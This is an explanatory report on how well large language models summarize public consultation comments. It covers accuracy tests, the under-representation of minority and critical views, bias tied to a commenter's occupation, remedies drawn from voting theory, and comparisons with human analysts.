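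The software finds the ten comments by having an LLM write an imaginary comment on the issue, then searching for real ones with a similar meaning. In a test on 20 topics, this raised the share of on-topic comments among the first six from 49.0% to 84.4%. However, the search may favour familiar complaints because it starts from what an LLM predicts residents will say. The same evaluation also tested models' estimates of how common each topic was. Even when the prompt included the correct figure, one model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes replaced it with a different estimate on contested topics such as policing.

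Yan and colleagues also had 72 residents answer a survey, use VoicesView, and answer a second survey at least two days later. The residents actively used the tool for a median of about seven minutes. The share who saw the people who speak at council meetings as good advocates for their own concerns rose from 49% to 62%, although the change in the average rating narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057). The share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46%, and the share who could correctly state their city's rule on public comment rose from 53% to 74%.

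The last result is the least convincing. In the first survey, participants learned the correct rule immediately after they answered, so they may simply have remembered it. Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of VoicesView from the effect of taking the survey. The sample was also unusual, since 72% had at least a bachelor's degree and 4% were Republicans.

The rise in feeling heard is harder to interpret. These participants had not used VoicesView to say anything to the council; they had read and watched other residents. Yan and colleagues suggest that hearing someone else voice a shared concern may have a similar effect to voicing it oneself. But participants' belief that commenters can influence the council did not change, and VoicesView did not show them what the council did with the comments. A city could therefore make residents feel more heard without acting on anything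 they said. Fourteen participants asked for future tools to cover council decisions and follow-through, and one wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions."

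## How accurate are the summaries, and do they represent minority views fairly?

AOI's main accuracy test came from its Michigan project with Silent Cry, a nonprofit serving formerly incarcerated people and their families. In summer 2023, interviewers recorded about eight hours of video with 12 people, 10 of whom had been in prison, many for more than ten years. GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from the interviews, and each speaker checked the claims from their own interview.

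According to Turan and McKenzie, the speakers flagged 26 claims, or 4.91%. They wanted 15 removed, called 7 inaccurate and said 4 were under the wrong topic. AOI corrected the 11 inaccurate or misfiled claims, and the speakers approved the new versions. AOI reports a "revised error rate" of 2.84%, which counts only the 15 removed claims.

Neither percentage is quite an error rate. The removal requests included duplicates, and may have included accurate claims that a speaker preferred not to publish. Speakers judged that only 7 of the 529 claims (1.3%) misstated what they had said. AOI removed 15 claims before the final report, so the 2.84% is the share it cut, not the share that was still wrong.

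Results also varied widely between speakers. Six flagged nothing, while one flagged 5 of 37 claims (13.5%). Another speaker accounted for four of the seven inaccurate claims. With so few people, one careful reader or one difficult transcript can change the result. The AI Objectives Institute gives a worse figure for its reports in general, saying that up to 10% of the extracted opinions were redundant or misfiled.

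AOI found no hallucinated claims among 529 in Michigan and advises users to check for conflation instead. This is sensible for a small project, but even if the claims were statistically independent, that result would be compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a report with 4,000 claims could contain more than 20 that nobody made.

The larger gap in the test is that nobody counted what GPT-4 had left out, because speakers judged only the claims it had written. AOI noticed one omission, the story of the woman who repaired an abandoned house. That omission could not affect the error rate, because it left her no claim to flag. If GPT-4 had ignored half of what every speaker said and recorded the rest just as accurately, the rate could still have been 4.91%. Turan and McKenzie conclude that LLMs are better at finding broad themes than at picking out specific,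 interesting details.

### A larger test of minority views

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), which Polis's developers wrote with researchers from the AI company Anthropic, warned that LLM summaries might favour majority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this on a much larger scale than AOI had.

The researchers asked ten questions, each to a different group of 300 Americans, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 in four respects: how well it reflected their perspective,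 how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Asking people to rate every new summary would be too expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, so DeliberationJudge is still unreliable about any single opinion. Its averages over thousands of opinions are more trustworthy, as long as its errors aren't mostly in the same direction.

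The researchers used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 LLMs. The overall scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. These scores are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled so that a 1 became 0.25 and a 5 became 0.75. A score of 0.622 therefore corresponds to about 4 out of 5, and 0.550 to about 3.4. The scores don't measure the share of opinions covered. The small model came surprisingly close to the best. Either summarizing opinions is easy or, as seems likelier, the scores miss much of what separates a good summary from a mediocre one.

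Scores improved as the number of opinions in the input rose from 10 to about 100, and then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference when the researchers gave two models 500 and then 1,000 comments. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which tested summaries of news articles for political bias, also found that position had minimal effects. The transport official therefore probably has less reason to worry about where the wheelchair complaint appears in the input than about how few people made it.

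For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed the participant's life. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and the researchers counted those who answered yes as the minority.

Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than the majority. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, or roughly two-thirds of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly one-sixth of a point.

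People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also looked for opinions with unusual content. They converted each opinion into an embedding and used Local Outlier Factor, a method that identifies an opinion as an outlier if the space around it is much emptier than the space around its nearest neighbours. On tariffs, they took the most isolated tenth of opinions from each of three groups, those who expected a positive, negative or neutral impact, so that they would find unusual reasons as well as unpopular conclusions.

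The outliers also scored lower, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers repeated the exercise on all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The size of the minority therefore doesn't explain the gap, but DeliberationJudge might give oddly worded opinions low marks whatever the summary contains.

The two methods found mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. One person who claimed a minority opinion wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, which many others also thought. One of the outliers used AI to help ferment kombucha and didn't consider this a minority opinion. Local Outlier Factor measures how unusual an opinion is, not how much it matters. It might therefore pick out both the kombucha, which a summary of how AI has changed Americans' lives can reasonably leave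 out, and the ramp, which a summary of bus complaints needs to include. The study shows a consistent tilt towards common opinions, but a convener would still have to find out whether the missing ones were important.

It also tested ordinary prose summaries, where each sentence about one opinion leaves less space for others. Talk to the City's reports are longer and keep individual claims and quotes, so they might lose fewer rare views. AOI's omitted story shows only that these reports can lose some rare views.

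### Which people lose out

Governments already use LLMs to summarize public input. Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy drew responses from 11,383 people. The responsible department used several LLMs to sort the responses, with staff reviewing the work at several stages, and published summaries. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared 5,253 responses on two of the topics, education and public trust, with the official six-sentence summary of each topic. Mahajan measured how well a summary covered a response by the response's similarity in meaning to the closest sentence in the summary.

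Mahajan counted a response as excluded if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. By that rule, the summaries excluded 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals are not very informative, since about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies below that line. The differences between groups are more informative. The summaries excluded 88.1% of responses from people who expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, 78.6% from critics of educational technology, and none from people who wrote about workforce skills.

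The paper's first version also found that the official summaries covered the public's views less well than a handful of randomly chosen responses would have. This no longer held in a later abstract, where Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The summaries had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the software used to measure similarity. The later comparison still found the concentration among critics.

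Some of that concentration may come from writing style. A resident who writes "Keep this garbage out of our schools" may score far from an official sentence about concerns over classroom AI, even though the sentence covers the point. The measure also can't separate the effects of the LLMs from those of the staff who reviewed their output. Still, if the official summary covers critics of a policy least, a government should want to know why before relying on it.

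How accurately a model summarizes a comment can depend on who appears to have written it. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, took 182 comments on US environmental rules and removed any clues to who had written them. They then added an invented name and occupation to each comment and used eight LLMs to produce over 106,000 summaries. Every model kept less of a comment's meaning and used simpler language when the comment was attributed to a street vendor than when the same comment was attributed to a financial analyst. The effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names, and gender had no effect. Spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference.

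An experiment of this size can detect differences of about 0.04 standard deviations, so a consistent effect can still be small. A convener could guard against the effect by deleting names and job titles before processing, but this would not always work because an occupation can be part of the argument, as when a nurse asks for a later bus because her shift ends at midnight.

### Do newer models narrow the gap?

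Larger models did not represent minority views more fairly in the 2025 study, where every model's average minority gap on the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040. Size was an equally poor guide to political bias in *When Bigger Isn't Better*. The largest of five Qwen2.5 models had the least bias on one measure and the most on another.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what food shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93–96% accuracy. The two newest were slightly less accurate than the other two.

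The models differed far more in the themes they found. Averaged over five versions of the instructions, GPT-5.4 produced 237 themes and Mistral Medium 137. The labels from different models hardly overlapped. Their average similarity was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 when the same model received differently worded instructions. Some of the difference is only in wording, because the measure treats "cost" and "expense" as unrelated. Even so, the choice of model partly determines which topics an official sees, and the official could not tell this from a high accuracy score for support and opposition.

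This matters for Talk to the City's 2024 design because the later steps all depend on the first list of topics. More themes may make room for rare complaints, or may only split common ones more finely. Giving the models an expert's list of 17 categories removed most of the disagreement, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the different readings without showing which was right.

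All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But a stronger model would not remove every cause of the gap, because a request for six sentences about 2,500 responses forces any model to leave most of them out.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

In the Canadian audit, Mahajan also tested a remedy by building summaries from passages in the responses, chosen to cover as many views as possible. These were the same length as the official summaries but covered the responses better, including those not used in the selection. The improvement extended to the responses that were covered worst. The official summaries could therefore have covered the responses better without being longer. Quoting people directly also prevents invented claims and softened wording, though a set of extracts is harder to read than a paragraph.

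Choosing the extracts means deciding how much space to give a minority. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses a rule from voting theory called justified representation. If n people take part and the summary has room for k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all support the same statement must have at least one member who supports something in the summary. This stops a narrow majority from taking every place. The rule is still fairly weak, since two very popular statements out of seven may be enough to satisfy it. The paper proposes stricter versions that also require balance and diversity.

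For the bus consultation, with 4,000 people and seven statements, the rule protects groups of 572 or more. It would protect the three residents who complained about the ramp only if the summary had at least 1,334 statements. Proportional methods can represent a large minority fairly, but they cannot guarantee that a summary includes a rare complaint that matters for reasons other than how many people made it.

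*Generative Social Choice* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to statements that an LLM writes, but the guarantee then depends on how accurately the LLM answers questions about what participants think. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomized trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

A simpler remedy is to change the prompt. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, built on the finding that people reason better about counts than about abstract probabilities, so "30 out of 100 people" misleads them less often than "a 30% chance". When prompts framed the task in terms of frequencies, LLMs, especially larger ones, produced fairer summaries of opinions. Talk to the City users can already edit its prompts, so they could easily try this. Here too, a fair summary is one that reflects the mix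 of opinions, a standard that helps a group of 600 more than a group of three.

Participants can also correct the summary. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes candidate statements of common ground for a small group, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those rankings in a simulated election to pick one. Members then write critiques, and the system produces a revised statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the first statements gave the minority weight in proportion to its size, while the revised ones gave it more. The extra weight would distort an estimate of public opinion, but it could be useful to an official looking for objections that a majority had missed.

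### Compared with what?

Human analysts also omit and distort, so LLM summaries should be compared with human summaries of the same material. The few direct comparisons have produced conflicting results.

*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human analysts on interviews with healthcare workers from a stress-reduction trial. GPT-4o cost less and found comparable broad themes, but its analysis was less specific and less deep. AOI reached much the same view of GPT-4 in Michigan. The 2025 study used the human analysis as its standard, so it could not show what the human analysts had missed.

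Najera and colleagues had a human annotator and four LLMs label the same 40 comments, then let each revise their labels after seeing the LLMs' answers. The annotator's revisions often framed the comment in a way that no LLM had. This suggests a person reading alongside the models can add something, but the study had only one annotator, so it is hard to know how much another would have added or missed.

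Participants endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and it wrote them in seconds rather than minutes. But Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at the company that built it, tested a system specially trained for a different task. It writes statements of common ground, which are supposed to leave out the disagreements that a report on a consultation should include.

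None of these comparisons measured how many rare views a human team drops from thousands of answers, so the reply is plausible but unproven. It is strongest for organizations that could not afford a team. An official who read 200 of the 4,000 answers would probably miss all three ramp complaints, so an LLM that read every answer would do better even if it missed such complaints half the time.

An official who has read 200 of 4,000 letters knows that 3,800 remain unread. A polished report on all 4,000 doesn't show whether anything was left out, so the official may stop looking. Human analysts also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas many cities using the same model may all overlook the same kinds of complaint.

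### Who answered in the first place

Even a perfect summary can represent only the views of the people who took part. The AI Objectives Institute lists as one of the tool's assumptions that its users can survey a "sufficiently representative" sample, and the tool cannot correct for a poor one.

Who takes part depends heavily on how a government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations on AI in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with outreach and design. In Australia, only 36% of respondents were individuals, and about 24% were firms. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland write that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. If the city held its bus consultation at evening meetings, the nurse would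 be at work, and the summary could be accurate without mentioning the need for a bus after midnight.

Different groups also raise different concerns. In comments on proposed US federal rules, *DOCKET* (2026) found that companies wrote mainly about costs, law firms about whether the agency had legal authority, and labour unions about safety. No single group raised every concern.

A government also can't fill the gaps by having an LLM imagine what the missing people would say. *DOCKET* had LLMs generate comments from such groups and found that 60% of the claims were about procedure, compared with 16% in the human comments. Claims from personal experience fell to 0.8%. For example, a simulated wheelchair user might well have asked the city to extend the comment period, but would probably not have mentioned a bus leaving without them.
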